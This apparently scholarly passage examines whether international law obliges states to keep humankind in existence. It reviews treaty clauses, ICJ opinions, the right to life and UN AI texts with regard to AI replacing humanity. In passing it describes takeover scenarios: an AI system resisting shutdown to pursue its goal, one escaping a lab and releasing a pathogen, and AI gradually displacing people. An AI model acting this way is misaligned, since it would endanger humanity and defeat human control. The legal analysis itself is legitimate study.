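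A declaration can also put a subject on the agenda. Governments that have promised to consider future people can ask each other what they have done about it, and civil servants can cite the promise when they request a budget for foresight. Soft law is quicker to negotiate than a treaty, which is an advantage because AI changes faster than diplomats usually work. States may also accept wording in a declaration that they would refuse in a treaty.

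Sceptics reply that states choose non-binding texts because they do not want obligations, and that lawyers should respect that choice. The French jurist Prosper Weil argued in 1983 that blurring the line between law and non-law weakens the law, because governments can then treat binding rules as negotiable too. Jan Klabbers, a Dutch scholar of international law, argued in 1996 that soft law is redundant, because courts have to decide whether a text binds the parties and a category in between serves no purpose. A declaration may also reduce the pressure for a treaty, since governments can point to it as proof that they have acted.

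Neither declaration on future generations would stop a government or company determined to ignore it, as the sceptics say, but the sceptics underestimate the effect of a text that people keep using. Dissidents who used the Helsinki Final Act could point to particular promises, such as letting families reunite across borders, and show that officials had broken them. It is much harder to show, before it is too late, that a government has failed to "strive" for the perpetuation of humankind, and UNESCO created no conferences where anyone could raise the question. The perpetuation clause would be more useful for holding governments to their commitments if they first agreed on what striving requires in practice, for example testing an AI system for dangerous capabilities before deployment.

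## Clauses on the survival of humankind elsewhere in international law

No treaty requires humankind to continue. One that did would bind its parties, and a lawyer who could cite it would hardly need UNESCO's perpetuation clause. Many binding texts do, however, contain clauses that take human survival for granted or treat its loss as a disaster.

These clauses fall into three kinds. Benefit clauses protect something, such as whales or a stable climate, for future generations. Danger clauses name a threat to all humankind, usually war. Status clauses treat humankind as the owner or holder of something, such as the deep seabed. A clause in a treaty's preamble explains why states made the treaty and helps lawyers interpret it, while a clause in an operative article can create duties.

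| Text | Kind | Where the clause stands | Whom it binds | Human continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling convention (1946) | Benefit | Preamble | Parties, only as a guide to the articles | Presupposed |
| World Heritage Convention (1972) | Benefit | Article 4 | Each party, for heritage on its territory | Presupposed |
| Climate convention (1992) | Benefit | Article 3(1) | Parties, as a guiding principle | Presupposed |
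| UN Charter (1945) | Danger | Preamble | UN members, only as a guide to the articles | Presupposed |
| Resolution 1653 (1961) | Danger | Operative paragraph | Nobody | A reason to ban the use of nuclear weapons |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Danger | Preamble | Parties, only as a guide to the articles | A reason to limit nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | Danger | Preamble | Parties, only as a guide to the articles | A reason to ban nuclear weapons |
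| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Status | Article I | Parties | Presupposed |
| Law of the sea convention (1982) | Status | Articles 136 and 137 | Parties | Presupposed |

### Benefit clauses

In the preamble of the 1946 whaling convention, governments recognised an interest in "safeguarding for future generations the great natural resources" that whale stocks represent. They mainly wanted future generations to have whales to hunt, and the preamble ends with the orderly development of the whaling industry. In its 2014 judgment in Australia's case against Japan over Antarctic whaling, the International Court of Justice found that the preamble supported both conservation and hunting, so the preamble did not settle how to read the convention's exception for scientific whaling. Japan lost because of how it had designed its research programme.

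The World Heritage Convention is stricter. Under Article 4, each party has a duty to ensure the "transmission to future generations" of the cultural and natural heritage on its territory, and must do all it can to that end. In 1983 a majority of Australia's High Court held that the convention imposed real obligations, which allowed the federal government to stop a dam in the Tasmanian wilderness.

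A lawyer could argue that a state which helped to end humankind would breach Article 4, because heritage can't be transmitted without anyone to receive it. That is probably correct, but the breach would be the state's failure to pass on heritage such as cathedrals and national parks, not the extinction itself. The argument also wouldn't apply to a state that preserved its heritage while people elsewhere caused the extinction.

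In Article 3(1) of the climate convention, states agreed that they "should" protect the climate system "for the benefit of present and future generations of humankind". The word "humankind" makes it hard to argue that these future generations could be machines. But the article is about the climate, so a state could comply with it and still build an AI system that ended humankind, as long as the system did little harm to the climate.

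Maggio (1997), in *Inter/Intra-Generational Equity*, described references to present and future generations in such treaties as regular and "seemingly obligatory". He took them as a sign that fairness between generations had become integral to international law on the environment and development. But they may show the opposite, since negotiators can easily repeat an expected phrase that requires nothing of them.

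Maggio also reports a dispute about what these clauses protect. Ismail Serageldin of the World Bank argued that people need not leave the next generation the same stock of natural resources, as long as they leave it at least as many opportunities. For example, a country could use up some of its oil and spend the money on educating girls. Others insisted that duties concerning non-renewable resources extend only to future generations of one's own country. Both positions make some sense for oil but not for human survival, because no investment can compensate a generation that never exists, and the survival of humankind cannot be divided by country.

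### Danger clauses

The UN's founders began the Charter with their determination "to save succeeding generations from the scourge of war". Saruwatari Zavala traces the concept of future generations in international law to this preamble. The founders wanted to spare their descendants what people had suffered in two world wars. Most of them cannot have been thinking of a war that would leave no succeeding generations, because they signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb.

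On 27 October 1961, the General Assembly declared that concern for the future of mankind and "the fundamental principles of international law" made all states responsible for actions that might harm existing and future generations of other peoples through radioactive fallout. The Assembly did this 36 years before UNESCO's declaration and went further in one respect, by claiming that the responsibility already existed in law. But the responsibility covered only harm from fallout, and for future generations that meant biological harm to people who would be born.

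Four weeks later, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1653, which called the use of nuclear weapons a crime against mankind and civilisation. It also declared that a state using them would be waging war "against mankind in general" as well as against its enemy. Its stated reason was that peoples who had no part in the war would suffer too, an argument that would hold even if most of them survived. The text had passed in committee by 60 votes to 16 with 25 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *1063rd Plenary Meeting* (1961), but its support fell to 55 votes to 20 in the final vote.

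The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 binds nearly every state, including the United States, Russia and China. Its preamble refers to "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war" and to the need to make every effort to avert one. The articles impose narrower duties. Most parties must not acquire nuclear weapons, and Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The preamble creates no obligation of its own, so a party does not breach the treaty merely by making too little effort to avert nuclear war.

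In the preamble of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, states declared that the consequences of these weapons have "grave implications for human survival". No other treaty in the table mentions human survival so directly. Article 1 forbids the parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use the weapons. More than 70 states have joined, but none has nuclear weapons.

Danger clauses come closer than the others to a duty to perpetuate humankind, because their drafters treated harm to all humankind as a reason to make law. But the law they made was about particular weapons. The same reason would also count against other things that could harm all humankind, but states would have to make another rule to prohibit them.

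### Status clauses

The UN General Assembly (1961) recognised "the common interest of mankind" in the peaceful use of outer space. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 describes the exploration and use of space as "the province of all mankind", and Article II prohibits states from appropriating any part of space. Article V describes astronauts as "envoys of mankind".

States went further with the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. According to Saruwatari Zavala, the Assembly first recognised mankind's common interest in it in 1967 and declared it the common heritage of mankind in December 1970. The 1982 law of the sea convention made this binding on its parties, which do not include the United States. Under it, all rights in the seabed's minerals "are vested in mankind as a whole", and an international authority in Jamaica acts on mankind's behalf.

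This shows that humankind can hold rights in international law, but it doesn't follow that humankind must be protected from destruction. Someone looking for a norm against AI replacement could argue that a right needs a holder, so the holder must be preserved. However, a company also holds rights, and its shareholders may still decide to wind it up, in which case the law determines who gets its property.

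If AI systems displaced humankind and began mining the ocean floor for metals, a lawyer could object to the mining because the convention forbids any state, person or company to appropriate those minerals. The mining would matter far less to humanity than the displacement, however. If a few thousand people survived in a reserve, they would presumably still own the minerals in law, if not in practice.

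### The International Court of Justice on future generations

In its opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) described the environment as the living space of human beings, "including generations unborn", and warned that radiation could cause genetic defects and illness in later generations. It also found that nuclear weapons could destroy "all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet".

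Despite these statements, the Court considered the weapons' effects on later generations only as facts to take into account when applying the law on the use of force and armed conflict. It did not identify a duty owed to future generations. It also held that states had not meant their environmental treaties to deprive them of the right of self-defence.

The Court's conclusion is the part of the opinion hardest to reconcile with the view that international law already requires humankind to continue. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), using nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict, but the Court could not decide whether it would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, which passed on the casting vote of the president,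 Mohammed Bedjaoui. In a separate declaration, Bedjaoui cautioned against placing a state's survival above that of mankind, but the Court did not rank the two.

If a settled rule protected humankind's existence, the judges would have had an easy answer for any use of nuclear weapons that endangered everybody. But the General Assembly had asked about every possible use, including a small bomb dropped on a warship far from land, and the Court may have hesitated over such cases.

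The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* has a separate section on the damage that nuclear weapons do to future generations. Weeramantry argued that the rights of future generations had already become part of international law, but the Court's majority did not share this view.

The Court returned to the subject in its climate change opinion of 23 July 2025, which it adopted unanimously (IISD, *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action*). It called climate change an "urgent and existential threat" (Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere 2025, *ICJ*). But it derived states' duties from treaties, human rights law and customary law, and did not suggest that an existential threat creates a duty of its own.

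The opinion, which the United Nations circulated as a General Assembly document, also contains the Court's fullest discussion of intergenerational equity, or fairness between generations. The judges explained it as the idea that people now living are "trustees of humanity" who must preserve "dignified living conditions" and pass them on. Humankind is therefore more likely the beneficiary of the trust than the thing to be preserved. Taken alone, the phrase "trustees of humanity" could mean that the trustees must preserve humankind itself, which would be very close to UNESCO's perpetuation clause.

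The judges said that a court may use equity to choose between possible interpretations of a rule, but not to set the rule aside or go beyond the law. They treated intergenerational equity the same way, as a guide to interpreting existing rules. Governments must give "due regard" to future people's interests when they carry out their duties under treaties and customary law.

If a treaty required states to control dangerous AI systems but left unclear whether "dangerous" included harm a century from now, intergenerational equity would be a good reason to include such harm. But it could not create a rule against an AI project that no existing rule covered.

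Lalonde (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, criticises the Court for treating intergenerational equity as essentially symbolic. The Assembly had deliberately mentioned future generations in both of its questions, but Lalonde says the judges mostly referred to "present and future generations" together. He adds that they did not recognise future people as holders of rights or clarify which duties states owe to them in particular. He also objects that, under the prevailing approach, courts can act only after some of the harm has happened.

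Lalonde helped bring a petition to the Court on behalf of future generations, so he had reason to hope for more from the opinion. His last objection is especially important for AI replacement, because if a court acts only after the harm has happened, there may be nobody left to sue. His other objections are less persuasive as criticism of the judges, who have to apply the law that states have made. But if even a sympathetic lawyer could not find a distinct duty to future people in the opinion, it is unlikely to contain a duty about their existence.

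### The 2015 draft on the rights of humankind

A draft Universal Declaration of the Rights of Humankind comes much closer to a norm against AI replacing humanity. In June 2015 the French president, François Hollande, asked Corinne Lepage, a former environment minister, to report on existing initiatives to recognise rights of humanity. He wanted to use that December's climate conference in Paris to advance the idea. On 25 September Lepage and her team delivered a report and the draft declaration, which contains four principles, six rights and six duties.

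The third principle, the "continuity of human existence", calls for prudent human activities that preserve humanity and the Earth, and for every effort to prevent serious or irreversible consequences across generations. Unlike the treaty clauses, it makes humankind's continuation an aim in its own right. The drafters described UNESCO's 1997 text as a historical forerunner and quoted Hans Jonas's demand that human action be compatible with the permanence of "genuine" human life. Jonas's influence is therefore certain here, though it is only a possibility for the UNESCO declaration.

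The drafters were thinking mainly of the environment. Their comments on the third principle of the *Déclaration universelle des droits de l'humanité* use chemicals that cause cancer, mutations or infertility as examples. Article 14 is more relevant to AI, because it gives present generations the duty to guide scientific and technical progress towards the preservation and health of the human species and other species. Researchers would therefore have to pursue the right goals as well as avoid harm. The drafters added that they did not oppose progress.

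Article 10, however, gives humankind the freedom to determine its own fate, and someone who favoured AI successors could argue that this includes the freedom to hand over to them. The drafters' comments count against that interpretation. They wanted such choices to take account of the long term and of later generations, whereas a generation that chose to be the last would leave later ones no choice. The drafters also contrasted human rhythms with those of "techno-science" and the financial markets.

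The draft has no legal force, and Lepage's team called even its intended legal effect "modest". They hoped that repetition in later texts might turn some of it into customary law, or that the draft might lead to a treaty. They discussed it with the French foreign ministry, and both sides agreed that the continuity of humanity "in no way" calls France's strategic interests into question. France is a nuclear power, so this presumably meant that the principle would not affect its nuclear arsenal. The agreement made the draft easier for the government to accept, but it also shows that a state can support humankind's continuation in principle while keeping weapons that threaten it.

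The French hoped that the General Assembly would adopt the text in 2016, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Humankind* (2015), which dismissed the draft as a petition meant to display French leadership. The Assembly has not adopted it. Nos Colonnes, a website about Freemasonry, reports that several governments, local authorities and associations support the text and that two Masonic bodies have signed it. Anyone who shares its principles may sign, so these endorsements are much weaker evidence of what states accept than a UN vote would be. Its supporters are still active, and the programme of *La Déclaration Universelle des Droits de l’Humanité* (2025), a conference at the UN in Geneva in May 2025, gives an expected attendance of 500.

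### Whether the clauses add up to a rule

States wrote the treaty clauses to prevent destruction, depletion and appropriation. An AI system that killed everyone would have results like those of a nuclear war, so the reasons behind the danger clauses would apply to it almost unchanged. The resemblance is weaker if people gradually hand over their economy and government to AI, because that could happen without any explosion, depletion of whale stocks or claim to the seabed.

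A clause on human survival could apply to AI even if its drafters didn't have AI in mind. In 1996, the International Court of Justice rejected the argument that humanitarian law, the rules that limit how armies fight, did not cover nuclear weapons because most of the rules were older than the weapons. It held that the rules apply to weapons "of the past, those of the present and those of the future", so armies that use AI must obey them too. But the Court was applying general rules that already existed, such as the ban on attacking civilians. Anyone using the same reasoning about human survival would first have to find a general rule that protects it.

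Supporters of such a rule could argue that all the clauses share the premise that it matters whether humankind continues. Otherwise it would be pointless to save whales for future generations, to fear a war because it would devastate mankind, or to hold the seabed as mankind's heritage. Nearly every government has accepted several of these texts, often in binding form. On this view, states agreed so completely on perpetuating humankind that they rarely saw a need to write it down.

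A lawyer could find a formal basis for this argument in "general principles of law", which the Court's Statute lists as a source of law alongside treaties and custom. Most come from national legal systems, but the International Law Commission has suggested that others can form within international law if the community of nations recognises them as intrinsic to that system. The continuation of humankind seems a good candidate, because without people there would be no states and no international law.

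This argument wrongly derives a requirement from an assumption. Like the 2024 Declaration's statement that future generations "will inherit" the planet, benefit and status clauses show only that states expect humankind to continue. Danger clauses show that states would consider its destruction terrible. Neither attitude amounts to accepting a legal duty to prevent every outcome in which humankind ends. Some governments also doubt that general principles can form within international law in the way the Commission suggests.

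The Court's reasoning about resolution 1653 supports the same conclusion. The Assembly had cited the Charter and older agreements on cruel weapons, and then applied their general rules to nuclear weapons. The Court inferred that no specific customary rule against nuclear weapons existed, because the Assembly could otherwise have referred to it. The Assembly also cited no rule that humankind must continue, which suggests that no such rule existed either, since it would have been an obvious one to cite against weapons that could end humankind.

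The law of genocide also shows how little states have written about humankind as a whole. Under the 1948 convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", and the Court insisted on this element when some states argued that using nuclear weapons would be genocide. Somebody who wanted AI to replace all humans might not single out any of these groups. It would be absurd if killing one people were genocide but killing everyone were not, and a court might well find a way around that result. But the definition shows that the drafters were thinking of crimes that some people commit against others, and assumed that there would be survivors to try them.

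States that wanted to close this gap could follow the example of the nuclear treaties. The Court noted in 1996 that states had usually outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties, as with biological and chemical weapons. In a treaty on AI, states could name human survival in the preamble as the reason and prohibit particular conduct in the articles, such as releasing systems that their developers cannot shut down. They would not have to agree first on whether humankind has a general duty to continue.

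## Binding duties that could protect human survival: the right to life and precaution

Nearly all states have accepted a legal duty to protect the lives of individual people, though they have no general duty to keep humankind in existence. The Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the duty to protect life already obliges governments to regulate AI, because AI might cause human extinction. If they are right, a government that ignores this risk is breaking the law today, regardless of UNESCO's perpetuation clause.

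Their argument runs as follows:

1. Under the precautionary principle, states may not wait for scientific proof before acting against a threat of serious or irreversible harm.
2. This is a general principle of international law, so it applies to AI as well as to the environment.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people, including from private companies.
4. Combined with precaution, the right to life also covers threats whose probability nobody knows, such as extinction through AI.

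Few lawyers would dispute that states must protect people from dangerous companies. It is much less certain that precaution applies outside environmental law, or that human rights law covers a threat when experts disagree about whether it exists.

### Precaution outside environmental law

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to put off "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. In climate negotiations a year earlier, Vanuatu's ambassador had argued that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

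Druzin and colleagues show that states have also written precaution into treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and into the food safety rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). But two rulings cited in their footnotes are good evidence against a general principle. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that precaution, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. These rulings are old, but the more recent international rulings that Druzin and colleagues cite concern seabed mining, marine pollution and other environmental matters. The EU's courts apply precaution to public health, but as a principle of EU law.

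The demands of precaution are also unclear. The Rio wording rules out one excuse for inaction but does not specify how much a government must do. The Australian jurist James Crawford thought the principle could mean that states are justified in regulating an uncertain risk, which would permit them to act but not require it. Such a permission could still help, for example, a state that banned imports of a dangerous AI system and had to defend the ban before a trade tribunal. The strictest version of the principle would make developers prove that their systems are safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI but admit that it lacks international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof this way in a dispute over pulp mills.

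The American law professor John McGinnis argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risk is not. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. This is a good reply to McGinnis, but showing that precaution is sensible policy doesn't establish that states have accepted it as law.

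### What the right to life requires

Article 6 of the 1966 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits the arbitrary deprivation of life and requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. The prohibition binds only states and their agents, so it would apply to an army whose AI system killed civilians. But companies build most advanced AI, and human rights law does not yet bind them directly. The duty to protect life is more useful here because it obliges states to control what companies do.

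The most detailed official account of that duty is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*. The Committee, a body of 18 independent experts who monitor the Covenant, adopted it in 2018. General comments do not bind states, but the International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it gives the Committee's interpretations great weight. The most relevant points are:

- States must adopt laws or other measures to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private companies. They can breach this duty even if nobody dies.
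- The threat or use of weapons of mass destruction is incompatible with respect for the right to life. States must stop such weapons from spreading and destroy their stockpiles.
- States should not develop and deploy autonomous weapons unless it is clear that their use would comply with the right to life and other international law.
- Environmental degradation and climate change threaten the ability of "present and future generations" to enjoy the right to life. States should pay "due regard" to the precautionary approach.

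Each of the last three points would help a case about human extinction if it were broader. The Committee objected to weapons of mass destruction partly because they can destroy human life "on a catastrophic scale", and an AI system might do the same. But it tied disarmament duties to states' existing obligations, and no comparable treaty on AI exists. The passage on autonomous weapons comes close to requiring developers to prove safety, but it covers only weapons. Future generations and precaution appear together, but in a paragraph about the environment.

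The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to hazardous sites. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip next to an Istanbul slum and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities. The court found Turkey responsible and held that states must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues reasonably conclude that the same duty applies to a company developing dangerous AI.

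### Threats that may not exist

The Istanbul authorities knew that rubbish tips produce methane and that methane explodes, but Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists disagree about whether the threat from AI exists at all. In cases about protecting particular people from criminals, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate" risk. Druzin and colleagues consider this test too narrow for dangers to society at large. They point out that in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) the Human Rights Committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to islanders in 10 to 15 years.

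That case gives them less support than they suggest. The Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to family life and to their culture. It found no violation of their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islands. The right to life can therefore cover a distant threat, but a case about one is hard to win.

Judges have come closest to addressing human extinction in a German case about a particle collider. A German woman feared that experiments at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, would create tiny black holes that would destroy the Earth. CERN is immune from lawsuits in its member states, so she asked the German courts to make the government intervene. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) held that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before the state must act. If a scientific project might cause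 harm on an "apocalyptic" scale, current science must rule that harm out for practical purposes, but the state does not have to disprove every imaginable disaster.

A woman who feared that a particle collider would end the world lost her case in a German court because she could not explain coherently how that would happen (*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010). Even the scientists on her side claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. Another German court rejected her claims in 2012 for lack of evidence (*German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*). The European Court of Human Rights had already refused to stop the collider's launch (Swissinfo, *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*).

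Someone who brought a similar case about AI would have better evidence. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Researchers have also described ways this might happen, such as a system resisting being switched off because it couldn't achieve its goal if it were off. CERN's defenders could point to cosmic rays, which, according to Physics World, constantly cause more energetic collisions without destroying anything. AI developers have no comparable argument, because nobody has experience of AI systems far more capable than people.

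The German judges nevertheless left the scientific assessment to the government, and they applied Germany's constitution, not international law. A claimant who relied on their reasoning might force a government to assess the risk of extinction seriously, but would be much less likely to get a court to stop an AI project that the government had assessed and approved.

### Due diligence and harm across borders

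The duty to protect life is a duty of due diligence, so a state must make a reasonable effort but does not have to guarantee the result. How much it must do depends on the danger and the state's means, and the UN Human Rights Committee says the measures need not impose "disproportionate burdens". UNESCO also called for effort when it declared that people "should strive" to perpetuate humankind, but its declaration is not binding.

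Relying on due diligence also avoids the dispute over precaution. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". On this view, precaution is part of how a careful government behaves and doesn't have to be a separate rule of international law. This is the most convincing basis for Druzin and colleagues' conclusion.

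Due diligence is a weak constraint because states can largely choose how to comply. Druzin and colleagues argue that states must regulate, but deliberately leave open what the rules should contain. A government could set up a licensing office with three inspectors and claim to have done its duty. A court could call that inadequate but would struggle to say what would have been enough.

A neighbouring country's failure to regulate AI could be as deadly to people as their own government's. The Committee requires states to control companies whose activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights takes a similar view of environmental damage, but the European Court is more reluctant, as its ruling on the Portuguese climate case showed.

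States also owe each other a customary duty to prevent serious cross-border harm. It goes back to an arbitration between the United States and Canada that ended in 1941, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged American farms. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on this duty include activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, and many experts would describe advanced AI that way. But the articles cover only harm caused by an activity's "physical consequences", such as a burst dam or a leaking reactor. If an AI system sent instructions over the internet and somebody in another country followed them, it would be debatable whether any resulting deaths were a physical consequence of running the system.

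Enforcement would be hardest against the two leading AI powers. The United States has ratified the Covenant but does not let individuals complain to the Committee, and it has long denied that the Covenant applies outside its territory. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state. The ban on arbitrary killing is customary law, but it is much harder to show that states generally accept a customary duty to regulate uncertain technological risks.

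### Why the Genocide Convention fits poorly

Alexander and Simon (2026) claim that states must protect humans from AI as individuals, as members of communities and "as a species", citing the right to life and the Genocide Convention. They make this claim only in passing in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, which is mainly about whether AI systems could have legal rights and still be subject to a compulsory off-switch.

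The Genocide Convention does not support the part about the species, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a particular national, ethnic, racial or religious group. A company that caused extinction by accident, however recklessly, would have no such intent. An AI system might have something like an intention, but the Convention provides for punishing persons, by which its drafters meant human beings.

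States must also try to prevent genocide, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice held that this duty begins when they learn of a serious risk. But it added that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. With human extinction, nobody would be left by then to bring a case. The right to life is more useful because a government can violate it before anyone has died.

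### People killed and people never born

An AI system could escape from a laboratory and end humankind by releasing a pathogen that kills all eight billion people. Humankind could also end gradually, if people hand over one task after another to AI systems and have fewer and fewer children, until the last woman on Earth dies of old age, well cared for.

| Duty | The pathogen kills everyone | People die out peacefully |
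|---|---|---|
| Right to life | Breach if the state did not take reasonable precautions | No breach |
| Duty to prevent cross-border harm | Breach on the same condition, if the harm counts as physical | Probably no breach |
| Genocide Convention | No breach without intent against a protected group | No breach |

The UN Human Rights Committee defines deprivation of life as foreseeable and preventable "life-terminating harm or injury". The first case therefore involves eight billion violations of the right to life if the government could have foreseen and prevented the escape, while the second involves none because nobody suffers such harm. The right to life would even restrict a government that tried to prevent the second outcome by forcing people to have children, because the Committee requires states to ensure access to contraception and, in certain cases, to safe abortion.

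The Committee also interprets the right to life as including a life with dignity. This interpretation might help people whom AI systems kept alive in miserable conditions, but it would hardly help the woman in the nursing home.

The right to life does not cover everything that extinction would destroy, even when an AI system kills people. Derek Parfit saw an enormous difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. If one counts only violations of the right to life, the second war is worse because it kills about 80 million more people, and the loss of all later generations is not counted.

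### The perpetuation clause as an aid to interpretation

Article 3 of UNESCO's 1997 Declaration concerns humankind as a whole, so a lawyer could use it to interpret the right to life more broadly. The Declaration's non-binding status would not rule this out, since the Committee cites non-binding UN texts on police firearms and on business in its general comment. UNESCO's delegates also mentioned the Covenant in the Declaration's preamble, which suggests they saw the two texts as connected.

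The lawyer could make the modest argument that the clause helps determine how much care due diligence requires. If states have declared that humankind should continue, its end is a harm beyond the individual deaths, and governments should take even a small chance of it very seriously. A more ambitious argument is that a state does not fully protect human life by law if it lets humankind end, even peacefully. Only this second argument would cover the woman in the nursing home.

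A court would have good reasons to reject this argument. Article 6 gives the right to "every human being", and a court cannot find a violation without a person whose right was violated. Courts use aids to interpretation to choose between possible meanings, and "deprived of life" cannot reasonably mean dying of old age without descendants. The International Court of Justice set the same limit in its 2025 climate opinion, which allowed fairness between generations to guide how existing rules are interpreted but not to extend them. Judges might also hesitate to read a commitment to human survival into a human rights treaty when governments left that commitment out of their own declaration in 2024.

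The modest argument is more likely to succeed because judges would only have to take extinction more seriously in cases where people would be killed anyway. For example, a claimant could use it to argue that a safety inspection adequate for a chemical plant is inadequate for an AI system that might kill everyone.

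## What UN texts on AI say about human survival

Between November 2021 and August 2025, UNESCO and the UN General Assembly adopted at least six texts that deal wholly or in part with AI. Governments did not promise in any of them that humankind will continue. They mostly promised to share the technology fairly, respect human rights and keep people responsible for what AI systems do. Keeping people responsible helps against some forms of AI replacement, but it does not stop a person who takes full responsibility from letting AI systems take over.

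### Seven terms in four texts

Four of the texts are about civilian AI from beginning to end:

- UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021);
- resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024);
- resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024);
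- resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments.

The table shows how often seven terms occur in each, and which passage comes nearest to a commitment on human continuity.

| | UNESCO, 2021 | 78/265, March 2024 | 78/311, July 2024 | 79/325, August 2025 |
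|---|---|---|---|---|
| "survival" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "extinction" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "existential" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "humankind" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "future generations" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "human control" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "human oversight" | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest passage | No human community should be "harmed or subordinated" | States should stop using AI systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights | AI systems should be "human-centric" | Governments will discuss "robust human oversight" |

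UNESCO's delegates used the word "existential" once, to describe the environment as a necessity for humanity, not to discuss dangerous AI. They used "future generations" twice. One mention is in the title of the 1997 Declaration, which appears in a long list of earlier texts. The other is in a list of objectives, where the delegates wanted "to safeguard the interests of present and future generations" throughout the life of an AI system. That objective repeats the idea of Article 1 of the 1997 Declaration, not the perpetuation clause.

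A word search can miss a promise that governments made in other terms, so the passages themselves matter more than the counts.

### UNESCO's recommendation of 2021

UNESCO's recommendation contains the strongest promises. Because it is a formal UNESCO recommendation, governments must report on what they have done about it, although they apply it "on a voluntary basis". The United States was outside UNESCO from the end of 2018 until 2023, so it had no vote on the text.

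The best-known promise is that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. If a decision may have an effect that is irreversible or hard to reverse, "final human determination should apply". For example, software may recommend which patient gets the last ventilator, but a doctor should decide.

Human extinction would be irreversible, so the rule surely applies to a decision that might cause it. But the rule only requires that a human make the final decision, and does not limit what that person may decide. If the head of an AI company personally approved the release of a system likely to kill everybody, her approval would count as a final human determination.

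The delegates also wrote that "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". A government that let AI systems run its economy, army and courts would be ceding control in more than a limited context, and a critic could argue that it had gone beyond what UNESCO's members had in mind. But the delegates were describing a choice that people have, in a paragraph about responsibility, and did not say that people may never cede more.

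The passage on subordination is more useful for arguing against replacement. Under paragraph 14, no human being or community should be harmed or subordinated, "whether physically, economically, socially, politically, culturally or mentally", at any stage in the life of an AI system. If AI systems kept a few thousand people in a reserve without a say in their future, those people would be politically subordinated, whoever or whatever had put them there. The paragraph also covers killing, which is harm, but it would not cover a population that stopped having children and died out in comfort.

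UNESCO's members also recommended that states not give AI systems legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and sign contracts. This would stop an AI system from owning land or a bank account in its own name. The barrier would be fairly weak, because an AI system could in practice run a company while a human director signed the papers.

On safety, the delegates asked for risk assessments and for measures to "preclude" harm to people and society. In the chapter on the environment, they wrote that the precautionary principle "must be favoured" if nobody can show that an AI application will have its intended effect or that its safeguards justify using it. A lawyer could argue that a system which might end humankind deserves at least as much caution as one that uses too much electricity, but the delegates did not make that comparison.

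UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence comes closest to the idea of replacement in a sentence on the long term. It says that AI systems "could challenge humans' special sense of experience and agency" and raise concerns about human autonomy, worth and dignity. This concern is about how people will see themselves once machines can do what only people could do before, so it assumes that people will still exist.

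UNESCO's members did not include their own perpetuation clause in the recommendation on AI, although it was the obvious place for it. This omission supports only limited conclusions, because they negotiated the text more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when few diplomats had reason to think about AI systems that could replace people altogether.

### The General Assembly's texts of 2024

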